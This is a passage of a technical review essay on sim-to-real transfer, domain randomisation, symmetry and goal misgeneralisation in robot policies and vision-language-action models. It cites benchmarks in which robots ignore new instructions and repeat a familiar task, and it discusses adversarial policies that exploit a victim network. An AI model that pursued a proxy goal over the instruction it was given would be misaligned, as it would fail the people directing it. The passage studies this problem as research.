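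A policy can fail because of its own network even when the physics stays the same. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between simulated humanoids, including one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the games. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random were far outside the runner's training, but they won less than 1 per cent. A blocker trained specifically to beat this runner won 86 per cent without ever standing up.

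When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of its games against the same opponent. The bodies and the physics had not changed, so most of the earlier losses came from the network's response to what it observed. Retraining the runner protected it from that blocker, but they could then train a new blocker that beat the retrained runner. Agents with simpler four-legged bodies were much less vulnerable, which suggests that the number of things a policy observes matters too.

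### Abrupt physics or a bad simulator

Smooth physics is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Walking robots and the cube-picking hand transfer despite repeated contact, which is not smooth, while an imitator can fail in a smooth and stable world. Reliable transfer seems to require a closed loop that shrinks errors across the situations the robot normally meets. The task still explains much of the evidence if the controller is counted as part of it. On this view, neural networks and varied training are useful ways to find a stable controller, but not the only ones.

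When contact makes transfer harder, the reason is less clear. Contact can raise K in the earlier bound because small differences grow faster, which is a failure of smoothness. But it also raises Δ because simulators model contact badly, and that isn't a failure of smoothness.

Researchers could separate the effect of abrupt contact from that of simulator error by training policies in one simulator and testing them in another, where they can set the size of the error, Δ. They might use one task, such as pushing a block into a slot, and vary the surfaces from soft foam to steel while holding Δ constant. The comparison should include linear and hand-designed controllers as well as networks, all with equal scores in the training simulator. If success falls as the surfaces get harder, abruptness is a cause in its own right. If success doesn't change with hardness but falls as Δ increases, contact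 is difficult mainly because simulators model it inaccurately, and better simulators should help. If networks with varied training still do better than other controllers with the same K, they must have learned something that smoothness and feedback do not explain.

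## How much depends on few known factors and physical symmetries

Covering every combination of conditions for a robot, with ten values for each factor that varies, takes 10ᵈ simulated worlds for d factors. That is 1,000 worlds for three factors and ten billion for ten. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters in about 100 million training steps. Even with a new world at every step, they could have covered every combination of only eight factors at ten values each.

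Their policy transferred anyway, and engineers still randomise many things at once. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robots for dexterous manipulation, varies the mass of objects from half to three times the normal value, along with friction, the layout of the scene, sensor noise and the look of every camera image. Training therefore can't work by covering every combination of these factors. On the task view, it works because far fewer factors affect the right action than appear in the simulator's settings.

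### Why a long list can act like a short one

A factor needs ten values only if its full range changes the outcome by about ten times the error the task can tolerate. If the change is smaller than the tolerable error, one value is enough. If four of 95 factors need ten values and the rest need one, the grid shrinks to 10,000 worlds. Small effects can still add up. If the other 91 factors each shift the outcome by 0.01, the total shift is 0.91 when all the shifts are in the same direction, but typically only about 0.1 when their directions are random.

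Factors can also combine into one. To push a puck slowly across a table, an arm must overcome a resistance of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the puck's mass and g gravity. A light puck on a rough table can need the same push as a heavy one on a smooth table, so ten masses and ten friction coefficients vary one quantity, μm, rather than creating a hundred separate cases. In a fast push, mass also matters separately because of inertia.

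Smoothness reduces the number of values needed for each factor, but smoothness alone doesn't stop these numbers from multiplying as factors are added. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) bounds the number of settings needed to come within ε of every possible one. For d parameters in a region of diameter B, where the quantity of interest has Lipschitz constant L, the bound is (4BL/ε)ᵈ. Halving L divides the bound by 2ᵈ, but the bound is still exponential in d.

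In linear control, the costs of uncertainty add instead of multiplying. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, consider an engineer who runs N experiments on a linear system with unknown parameters. The engineer estimates the parameters, randomises over the region that the data still allow, and picks the controller with the lowest average cost. Up to a constant factor, the leading part of the extra cost, compared with the best possible controller, is

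tr(H F⁻¹) / N.

The matrix H measures how much errors in the parameters harm control, and F measures how much one experiment reveals about them. If both are diagonal, with entries hᵢ and fᵢ, this becomes

(h₁/f₁ + h₂/f₂ + … + h_d/f_d) / N.

A parameter that makes no difference to good control has h = 0 and adds nothing, however uncertain its value. No method for turning such data into a controller can achieve a better rate as N grows.

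Fujinami and colleagues also show why an engineer shouldn't rely on the best estimate alone. Suppose the true system is x′ = 1.05x + u, the engineer estimates the 1.05 as 1.01, and control effort is penalised heavily. The best controller for that estimate is about u = −0.042x, but with it the true state still grows by 0.8 per cent a step. In their simulations of a system with three state variables, randomisation found stable controllers with fewer experiments than relying on the estimate did, although they could not prove this advantage. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) shows how to compute the best randomised controller efficiently by sampling new systems during training.

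These results assume that the model can represent the real system exactly. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when it cannot, even though they consider robustness to this kind of modelling error a key reason for randomisation's success in robotics.

### What memory adds

Sometimes no single way of reacting to the state works in every environment. Suppose a motor may be wired backwards, so that the next state is either x + u or x − u. Under the rule u = −kx, each step multiplies the state by 1 − k in the first case and by 1 + k in the second, and no k makes both factors smaller than 1 in absolute value. A policy with memory can apply one nonzero action, use the resulting change in the state to identify the wiring, and bring the state to zero with the next action.

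*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. Its simulator is a set of M worlds with finitely many states and actions, and one of these worlds exactly matches reality. Each training episode runs for H steps in a randomly chosen world, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The paper assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward among all policies that can use the whole history of the episode. It also assumes that in every world, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

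The gap is the reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for the real world. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

D √(M³ H log(MH)).

Since this grows roughly with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes. If any two worlds differ by at least δ in their next-state probabilities for some state and action, the gap grows only with a power of log H. Fickinger and colleagues later tightened this second bound to

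D M³ log(MH) log²(S/δ²) / δ⁴,

where S is the number of states. The gap is so small here because a policy can identify its world early and then act optimally in it. A policy without memory can't do this, so in the worst case its loss is proportional to H.

The proof of these bounds compares the trained policy with a hand-built one that explores, learns about its world and loses at most B in each world. The trained policy has the best average reward, so its average loss is also at most B. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one world is at most MB. If reality is a typical draw from the simulator instead of the worst case, the expected loss is at most B.

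The bound is far too loose to explain real robots' performance. With 1,000 worlds, D = 10 and a constant factor of 1, it falls below H, the largest possible loss, only after about 3.6 trillion steps, or more than 2,000 years at 50 steps a second. The coverage problem also remains in another form, because a grid with 10 values for each of d factors has M = 10ᵈ worlds.

For simulators with infinitely many worlds, Chen and colleagues divide by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If "close" means within a particular tenth of the range on each of d independent factors, that probability is 10⁻ᵈ. This version also requires the policy's total reward to change smoothly between worlds near the real one. Without that smoothness, the loss can be proportional to H even when the worlds have a simple linear structure, which supports the task view.

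The limit on D excludes cases of irreversible damage, which matters for physical robots because a robot that breaks while testing the floor can't use what it learned. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole on a moving cart, adds that the known bounds on this gap require a finite set of actions, while most robots act continuously. Fujinami and colleagues' result allows continuous actions, but only in linear systems and with data from the real system.

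Engineers can use recorded data to narrow the randomisation before training begins. In the method that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, an engineer fits a distribution over simulator parameters so that it makes the real robot's recorded movements as probable as possible. With more data, the distribution concentrates on the true parameters, if the simulator can represent the real robot and the recordings contain enough information to identify them. If the robot never slips in the recordings, many values of friction may fit equally well, and more recordings of the same kind won't narrow them down. Similarly, the training data in the coin game fit more than one goal.

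### Inferring the ground in half a second

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) made this kind of inference explicit in *RMA*, with a method called rapid motor adaptation. They first trained a four-legged robot in simulation with access to 17 hidden values: the size and position of its load, the strength of its 12 motors, and the friction and local height of the ground. One network compressed the 17 values into 8 numbers, which the policy used to choose its movements.

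The physical robot can't measure the hidden values, so the team trained another network to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half-second of joint positions, foot contacts and commands. When a leg doesn't move as commanded, the difference carries information about the load or the ground. The network was trained on episodes in which the robot acted on the network's own imperfect estimates, so it also learned from bad steps.

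| Policy | What it receives about the hidden values | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomisation | nothing | 62.4% |
| Direct identification | estimates of the 17 values | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | estimates of the 8 numbers | 73.5% |
| Expert | the true 8 numbers | 76.2% |

Half a second of history was almost as useful as knowing the true summary. Estimating all 17 values worked worse than ignoring them. Kumar and colleagues explain that different hidden values can have identical effects on movement, so the robot can't always tell them apart and doesn't need to. The 8 numbers only have to lead to the right action. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) applies the method to a two-legged robot, using about two seconds of history.

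The robot also coped with conditions that were not on the list. It had not trained on stairs or soft ground, but it crossed a foam mattress in every trial and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials. It succeeded in 90 per cent of runs on oily plastic. In one of these runs, two of the 8 numbers changed when its feet began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery.

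A robot without cameras senses the ground only through its own body, so very different surfaces can call for the same correction. This would explain why Valassakis and colleagues' random forces could replace a list of dozens of parameters. Engineers don't need to name every factor, as long as the missing ones affect the robot in ways that training covered. Otherwise the robot can fail. Kumar and colleagues report that their robot sometimes failed when it dropped suddenly on stairs or when rocks blocked several of its legs, and they recommend adding vision. These results fit the task view well, but they also show that a policy can gain a lot by learning to infer its conditions.

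### Learning every heading from one

A symmetry can remove a factor completely. Suppose a gripper must reach a block that lies 10 centimetres to its east, so the right action is to move east. If someone rotates the whole scene by 90 degrees, the block lies to the north and the right action is to move north. A policy π is equivariant if it always follows this pattern:

π(gs) = gπ(s),

where s is the scene and g a rotation. An engineer can build such a policy from a rule that works only when the block lies to the east. The program rotates the scene until the block is in the east, applies the rule, and rotates the movement back. A policy that has learned one heading has then learned them all. This divides a grid with ten headings by ten. If the task is also unaffected by shifts in two horizontal directions, and the grid has ten positions in each, the saving is a factor of 1,000.

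*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022) states when a controller can safely rotate its action along with the scene. Rotating both the scene and the action must leave the reward unchanged and rotate the resulting scene by the same angle. If Q(s, a) is the highest total reward available after action a in scene s, and g is a rotation, then Q(gs, ga) satisfies the same Bellman equation as Q(s, a). That equation has only one solution, so Q(gs, ga) = Q(s, a), and the best action in the rotated scene is the rotated best action.

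Equivariant networks, which have this rule built in, were compared with ordinary networks of similar size at controlling a simulated arm from overhead depth images. In one experiment, every training episode started with the objects in a single orientation, and the test used random orientations. Only the equivariant network succeeded. It had seen no more variety in training than the others, so its robustness came from the built-in symmetry. The task was equally symmetric for all the networks, so symmetry in the task is not enough unless the policy uses it.

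In other experiments, ordinary networks received extra training data made by rotating recorded scenes and actions. The equivariant networks still learned faster, and only they solved the three hardest tasks. Rotated examples can teach an ordinary network the symmetry, but it has to learn this in addition to the task.

The reward also has to be symmetric. An instruction to put a cup at the north end of a table breaks the symmetry, because "north" does not rotate with the table. An angled camera or the sight of the robot's own arm can also break it.

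Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, examine symmetries that hold only approximately, for example because an obstacle stands on one side of a room. At each state and action, let ε_R be the error in the reward that comes from assuming symmetry, and ε_P the error in the next-state probabilities. If no possible total reward exceeds V in size, the error after one step is at most

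δ = ε_R + 2γVε_P.

The error in the estimated value of any state and action is then at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, V is 100. If the wrong assumption changes the next state 1 per cent of the time at a single point, the bound on the error is 198, nearly the maximum possible difference of 200 between two total rewards. The true error may be much smaller, but a local violation can in principle make estimates inaccurate everywhere.

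In simulations by Chang and colleagues, the effect of strict equivariance depended on how close the symmetry was to exact. It was among the best methods for a swimmer with almost perfect symmetry. In a grid world, its performance fell faster than the other methods' did as the team added obstacles. On a reaching task with a realistic arm, where collisions and joint limits break the symmetry, strictly equivariant training became unstable or collapsed. The team avoided this by training a detector for places where the symmetry fails and using an unconstrained network there. They expect little benefit where something breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, as gravity can.

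### When nobody can list the factors

By contrast, a video game generator can produce endless levels that differ in more than a few physical factors. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, including a version of CoinRun. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents badly overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

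The number of factors that vary is a poor measure of difficulty unless their effects are smooth. A single number, the seed, determines each game level, but neighbouring seeds can produce completely different levels, so learning to play one helps little with the other. The puck simulator's 95 parameters are easier to handle because nearby values have similar effects.

Procgen also offers some support for the generalisation view. Ten thousand levels are a tiny fraction of what the generators can produce, yet agents trained on that many learned to play levels outside that set. Varied training worked without a list of known factors or a physical symmetry, but it required much more variety. As with CoinRun, this may be partly because the agents learned from images.

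*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows theoretically how many training environments it can take to rule out spurious features, which match the right answer only by circumstance. The method it analyses looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment, in the hope that these reflect the true cause of the right answer, while spurious features vary from one environment to the next.

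Suppose two spurious features, A and B, have average strengths of 3 and 1 in the first training environment and 1 and 3 in the second. Each feature's strength changes, but the sum is 4 in both environments. If the noise is also the same, the method can't distinguish the sum from a genuine cause. A third environment with strengths of 1 and 1 shows that the sum is unstable too, because it falls to 2. Without it, the classifier could rely on the sum and fail badly when both features reverse.

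In general, a stable combination has to satisfy one equation per environment and has one adjustable weight per spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in their linear model the method can fail unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and that it succeeds when there are more and they differ in sufficiently varied ways. When the features are nonlinear, the method can fail badly even with enough varied environments, unless the test data are similar enough to the training data.

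More training data can't solve the problem if nothing is known about how new situations will differ. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a learner that copies an expert. If the new environment leads the expert into states that never arose in training, even unlimited training data can't determine what the expert would do there. The proposed learner therefore compares its chosen policy with a small set of others that also fit the training data, and stops when any of them disagree. It needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not a list of the factors that differ. Stopping must also be safe, which it may not be for a drone in flight.

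### Whether an open-ended agent's situations have factors at all

Some of the conditions an agent faces can be listed. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) adapts domain randomisation to language-model agents that use software tools. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text, faulty physics with temporary errors from online services, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools. These are reasonable things to vary, and training on them may well make agents more dependable.

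However, this list describes disturbances around a task somebody has already specified. It leaves out most of the ways requests themselves differ, such as who is affected, what the user has left unsaid and which rules apply. Changing one word, for instance from "archive" to "delete", can also change the right action completely, so there is no reason to expect requests to have the smoothness that makes a robot's parameters manageable.

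Defenders of the generalisation view can reply that pretraining reduces this variety, because a language model may represent millions of differently worded requests through far fewer underlying concepts. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) provides some evidence for this. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta adapted a pretrained model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and reached 90 per cent of the performance of full training by adjusting only 200 numbers.

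That result shows that one narrow task needs few adjustments after pretraining, but an agent's situations could still vary in many ways. Balestriero and colleagues' photographs suggest that they do, since a few dozen features were enough to put nearly all the test images outside the hull of the training images.

A compact representation also has to preserve the differences that matter. Kumar and colleagues' network learned which differences to keep because the simulated robot earned less reward when it ignored an important one. In the original coin game, ignoring the coin did not reduce the reward, so the same kind of training could have discarded the coin's position. Millidge's argument suggests that pretraining may help, but a language model represents both the coin and the right-hand wall, and training still has to determine which of them guides its actions.

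In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, developers need more environments than there are spurious dimensions to rule those dimensions out, so the number needed could depend heavily on compression during pretraining. If pretraining left only 30 spurious dimensions, 31 sufficiently varied environments would be enough, but if it left 10,000, developers would need more than 10,000 environments. Nobody has measured how many spurious dimensions remain for an open-ended agent, and a real agent is not linear.

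## Whether a robot's goal transfers along with its motor skill

Researchers can test the skill view directly with robots that take written instructions, by keeping the arm, the objects and the physics the same and changing only the instruction. If the robot then competently does a different task from the one requested, its motor skill has transferred but its goal has not.

Most such robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work, usually under human control. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, give the usual objective, which is to raise

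E[ log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ | o, l) ].

Here o stands for the recent camera images and joint positions, l for the instruction, and the a's for the next few movements in the recording. The robot often carries out only the first part of the predicted movements before taking new images and predicting again. The network learns to predict what the demonstrator did next and receives no reward for reaching a goal.

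When each training scene comes with only one instruction, the network can infer the task from o alone. A policy that ignores l can then predict the movements, and so satisfy this objective, as well as one that uses it. In such data, "follow the instruction" is as hard to tell apart from "do the usual task in this scene" as the coin was from the right-hand wall in CoinRun.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

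LIBERO, the most widely used test for these models, is a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each, with 50 human demonstrations per task. The test tasks repeat the training tasks with slightly different starting positions, and leading models complete well over 90 per cent of them.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the LIBERO scenes with new instructions. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks, all feasible but rare or absent in the models' final training. In 15, the robot has to handle an object that used to be part of the background. Ten require a different object, ten are longer tasks with new targets, and 15 involve objects that the final training never included.

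Each model attempted each task 50 times. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completed the instructed task. They also recorded how often it touched the object from the scene's old training task, and how often it completed that task instead. These are the averages over the four suites:

| Model | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
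|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four models did the old task much more often than the one in the instruction. The robots could still move competently, since π0.5 completed the old task in 60.9 per cent of trials.

There are some exceptions to the averages. When the target was a former background object, π0 touched it in 70.9 per cent of trials and completed the instructed task in 34.4 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the old task. X-VLA completed 47.6 per cent of the long tasks as instructed and did the old task in only 9.1 per cent. Models can therefore follow a new instruction instead of repeating the old task, but it is hard to predict which models will do so and in which scenes.

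Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 to 69.1 per cent, π0.5's from 96.9 to 51.7 per cent, and π0's from 94.2 to 18.5 per cent. The first two models often performed the right task from the scene alone.

The exception was LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.0 per cent and π0.5 scored 10.2 per cent, about what a robot would score by always doing the same task. With instructions, both scored about 98 per cent. The same networks relied on the instruction much more where the training data had made it necessary than where it was redundant.

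This is less encouraging than CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the failure. A quarter of the standard LIBERO tasks require the robot to use the instruction, but the models still did not use it reliably in other scenes. This may be because each LIBERO scene is easy to recognise, so a network can learn one rule for the shared scene and another for the rest.

### How much of the failure is lack of skill

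A robot might fail at a new task because it lacks the motor skill. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from the scene in the tasks with former background objects and left the instructions unchanged. Success rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent for π0.5, from 34.4 to 51.1 per cent for π0, and from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT.

In roughly 30 per cent of trials, π0.5 had the skill the task required but did not use it when the familiar object was present. Lack of skill, or some other difficulty, probably explains most of its remaining failures and nearly all of OpenVLA-OFT's. The test doesn't show that the models understood the instruction, because removing the familiar object also makes it easier to pick the right one by chance.

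A second experiment strengthened the instruction's influence without retraining the VLA. At each step, the program calculates one set of movements with the instruction, a_with, and another without it, a_without. It then extrapolates from the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary VLA. Suppose the familiar object is to the left and the requested one to the right. Without an instruction the policy would move the hand 10 centimetres left, and with the instruction it would move 2 centimetres left. The instruction shifts the movement 8 centimetres to the right, but the hand still moves left. Setting ω to 1.5 increases the shift to 12 centimetres, so the hand moves 2 centimetres right. With ω = 3 it moves 14 centimetres right, which may be too far. Fang and colleagues found that excessive values made the robot less accurate.

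Using the same network for both calculations, with ω = 1.5, raised π0.5's success at the instructed tasks from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent and reduced how often it did the old task from 60.9 to 43.5 per cent of trials. When a separately trained network calculated the movements without an instruction, success at the instructed tasks was 21.7 per cent, and π0.5 did the old task in 36.2 per cent of trials. So the network had extracted some relevant information from the instruction but given it too little weight. Even with the separate network, π0.5 still did the old task more often than the new one.

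The team also fine-tuned π0.5 after randomly removing some of the instructions from the training data. This hurt performance, although the same method works well for image generators. On the tasks with former background objects, π0.5 completed the old task in 86.5 per cent of trials and the instructed one in 3.7 per cent.

### The same failure on a physical arm

Fang and colleagues repeated the test with a physical arm. For each scene, they trained π0.5 on twenty demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each alternative. They included no demonstrations of alternatives that involved an object not seen in the final training. They then tested each instruction ten times.

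The results depended heavily on the kind of instruction. In a scene with three cans of the same shape, the arm had practised picking up the Coke. When asked for Sprite or Fanta, it went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials. In a scene with three identical white cups, it had practised with the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, it went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials and picked it up each of those times.

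Another scene tested whether the robot would stop partway through a task it had learned. It had practised putting an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction was to put only the apple on the tray, it added the banana in eight of ten trials. It had the skill for the shorter task, which was the first half of the one it had practised. When the instruction's influence was strengthened, it stopped after the apple in seven of ten trials.

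The physical results also give some support to the generalisation view. The arm picked up a Rubik's cube in five of ten trials and a small basketball in six of ten, although neither object was in the final training. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the broad data that π0.5 had learned from earlier. They classify four of the five failures with the cube as picking a different object, so the robot's motor skill again generalised somewhat better than its tendency to follow instructions.

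### How an average can hide an ignored instruction

An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), had pointed to the same problem, but its headline number obscures it. *LIBERO-PRO* changed the LIBERO tasks in five ways: by altering the look of the objects, moving them, rewording the instruction, changing the task, or changing the surroundings.

With five changes and four suites, a model gets 20 scores, and its total is their average. OpenVLA's total is 0.52, even though it scored zero on all eight tests that moved the objects or changed the task. Its total comes from the other twelve, where the right movements are nearly the same as in training. A robot that did nothing but replay its training movements perfectly could score up to 12/20, or 0.60. π0.5 solved between 8 and 38 per cent of the tests with moved objects, depending on the suite, but its total is only 0.53.

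Zhou and colleagues also describe individual cases that suggest the robot was replaying motions. In one, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot made the same motions and tried to pick up the soup. It also put the dressing in the basket when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

The zeros for changed tasks are weaker evidence than they look. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes. A model tested in the usual way may therefore have received the old instruction and then lost points for following it. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores this affects. They cite an independent rerun, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 scored 0.04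 on changed tasks with the old instruction and 0.26 with the new one. Even 0.26 is low for a model that completes 97 per cent of the original tasks, but it is well above zero. Fang and colleagues scored the old and new tasks separately, so their results are more reliable on this point.

The same flaw could affect the scores for reworded instructions, because a model that never received the new wording would score as well as before. But in the rerun, π0.5 scored 0.96 with the new wording too.

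Moving an object while keeping the instruction the same mainly tests motor skill. In Singh and Kanjilal's trials, π0.5 solved every task with the objects in their usual places. When they moved the object it had to pick up, success fell to about 91 per cent at 7 centimetres, 60 per cent at 14, and 7 to 11 per cent at 28. The one-number controller also got worse gradually as its physics changed. Singh and Kanjilal's own model, RageVLA, loses much less when objects are moved because it was trained on rearranged scenes.

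### Newer benchmarks with higher scores

Newer models do much better on *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that varies the object layout, camera angle, robot's starting position, wording of instructions, lighting, background and sensor noise. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites published averages of 85.7 per cent for π0.5 and 83.9 per cent for VLANeXt.

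These scores show real progress in capability robustness but provide little evidence about goal robustness. LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions but keeps the task the same, so a robot can pass by doing the usual task for the scene. A score above 80 per cent on LIBERO-Plus is therefore compatible with π0.5's 13.2 per cent on LIBERO-CF.

In Higham and colleagues' results with reworded instructions, π0.5 and VLANeXt both did worst on LIBERO-Goal, the suite where the scene does not reveal the task. π0.5 succeeded in 70.6 per cent of trials there, compared with 90 to 95 per cent on three other suites, and VLANeXt succeeded in 50.2 per cent. With the original wording, both models had scored about 98 or 99 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. Some of the apparent robustness to wording on the other suites therefore probably comes from the models not needing the words.

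*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) is a broader test that compares 17 models on eight tasks. It applies 22 changes before a task starts and 20 while the robot is working, such as moving an object or blocking the camera. Changes made beforehand reduced average success by 25 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, and those made during the task reduced it by 17 to 33 points.

Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the better models. π0.5 succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time with both the original and the reworded instructions, but 60.7 per cent of the time under a group of changes that included moving objects and obstructing the robot's path. Like LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark is designed to keep each task's objective the same, so none of these figures measures whether a robot adopts a new goal. Helix 2.5's trials in unfamiliar homes don't measure this either, because they kept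 to three familiar chores.

### Models trained on more detailed instructions

The best contrary evidence comes from π0.7, a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. The company trained it on data from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and recordings of failed attempts as well as good ones. The prompt with each recording can include the overall task, the current step, a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. The engineers randomly left out parts of the prompt during training so that the model could work with any combination of them.

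Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows a wide range of open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. A kitchen allows many tasks, so a robot that always did the most usual one would fail most of the instructions. The team used the model without fine-tuning it for particular tasks, whereas the models tested on LIBERO-CF had just gone through training that tied each scene to very few tasks. LIBERO-CF may therefore partly measure how narrow final training affects a model that previously followed instructions better.

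The model folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry-folding data, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling the same robot remotely. This is strong evidence that a skill can transfer to a different body, but weaker evidence about goals, because the model had already been trained to fold on other robots and was explicitly instructed to do so here.

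In another demonstration, π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coached it by supplying each short-term goal. The robot had to carry out familiar kinds of movement in an unfamiliar order, so the demonstration shows that it can follow a series of goals as they arrive. To replace the coach, the engineers train a second policy on recordings of the coaching, and that policy then issues the steps. This shows that a policy can learn the series from examples, but the task is no longer new after that training.

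These results and the LIBERO-Goal scores suggest that a robot's goal transfers when training has included many instructions for similar scenes, so that the instruction helped the robot tell which task to do.

### A wrong goal or a failure to understand

Suppose a robot has practised picking up the middle cup, and it picks up that cup when someone asks for the left one. It may have learned a proxy goal, "do this scene's usual task", which would be goal misgeneralisation. It may instead have the goal of following instructions but have misunderstood "left". Or it may have no goal in any useful sense and be replaying a stored movement. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* warns that failures of this type alone do not establish memorisation.

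Replay seems the best explanation for OpenVLA. If it were reaching for a particular object, it should have succeeded at least occasionally when that object moved. Replay is a poor explanation for π0.5, which still found its target in about 60 per cent of trials after the target was moved 14 centimetres.

The physical results partly support the explanation that π0.5 misunderstood its instructions. The robot went for the Sprite or Fanta in 19 of 20 trials, which it would not have done if its only goal was to pick up the Coke. It followed instructions well when a brand name identified the object, but badly when they depended on a word such as "left", which many vision models handle poorly. The apple and banana trials fit this explanation less well. A robot that understands a two-step instruction should also understand the first step alone, but when given only the first step, the robot usually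 went on to do the second.

Fang and colleagues describe a policy's choice in a way that makes the dispute less sharp:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The first factor on the right is how likely an action is given only the scene, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If the scene makes the usual task 50 times as likely as the requested one, and the instruction fits the requested task 10 times as well, the usual task is still five times as likely overall, and the robot does it in five trials out of six. The robot has partly understood the instruction but has a strong tendency to do the usual task. Better comprehension would raise the 10, and training with several tasks per scene would lower the 50. The modest gains from strengthening the instruction suggest that both numbers need to change.

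Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- Researchers could show the robot's network the same camera image and ask it to point to the left cup. If it points correctly but the arm goes to the middle, the trouble lies in how the network uses what it has understood.
- They could replace the words with a picture of the desired result. Ai and colleagues found that such pictures often specify a goal more clearly than words, and that they improve how well π0.7 follows instructions. If a picture cures the failure, the words were probably the problem.
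- They could give the new instruction and also move the familiar object. A robot with a proxy goal would follow that object to its new place, whereas one that replays movements would reach for the empty spot.

If misunderstanding were the main cause, models with broader knowledge of language and images should do better. π0.5, which learned from a wider mix of robot and other data than its predecessor π0, completed slightly more of the instructed tasks on LIBERO-CF, 13.2 per cent against 9.6. But it also did the old task more often, in 60.9 per cent of trials against 45.0. This suggests that broader knowledge did not make the model less likely to do the old task, though the evidence is weak because the two models differ in other ways.

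## Whether varied training repairs goals as it repairs skills

Engineers make a robot's motor skills robust by varying its training. Even if robot results are weak evidence about open-ended agents, developers might be able to use the same method to give an agent the right goal.

Varied training may be less effective at repairing goals than skills. Friction affects nearly every step a robot takes, so a policy that handles it badly loses reward in most training worlds. One kind of variation can also substitute for another, as random forces did for Valassakis and colleagues. But a proxy goal reduces reward only in situations where pursuing it differs from pursuing the intended goal. CoinRun's varied levels did not teach agents to seek the coin, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

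### Average loss and worst loss

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which distinguishing situations occur but are rare. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and an agent with a proxy goal loses one unit of reward on those levels and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 0.001. Training is never perfect, and if it can end with any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best, it could end with this one. If every level the agent meets after training is distinguishing, its average loss rises to 1.

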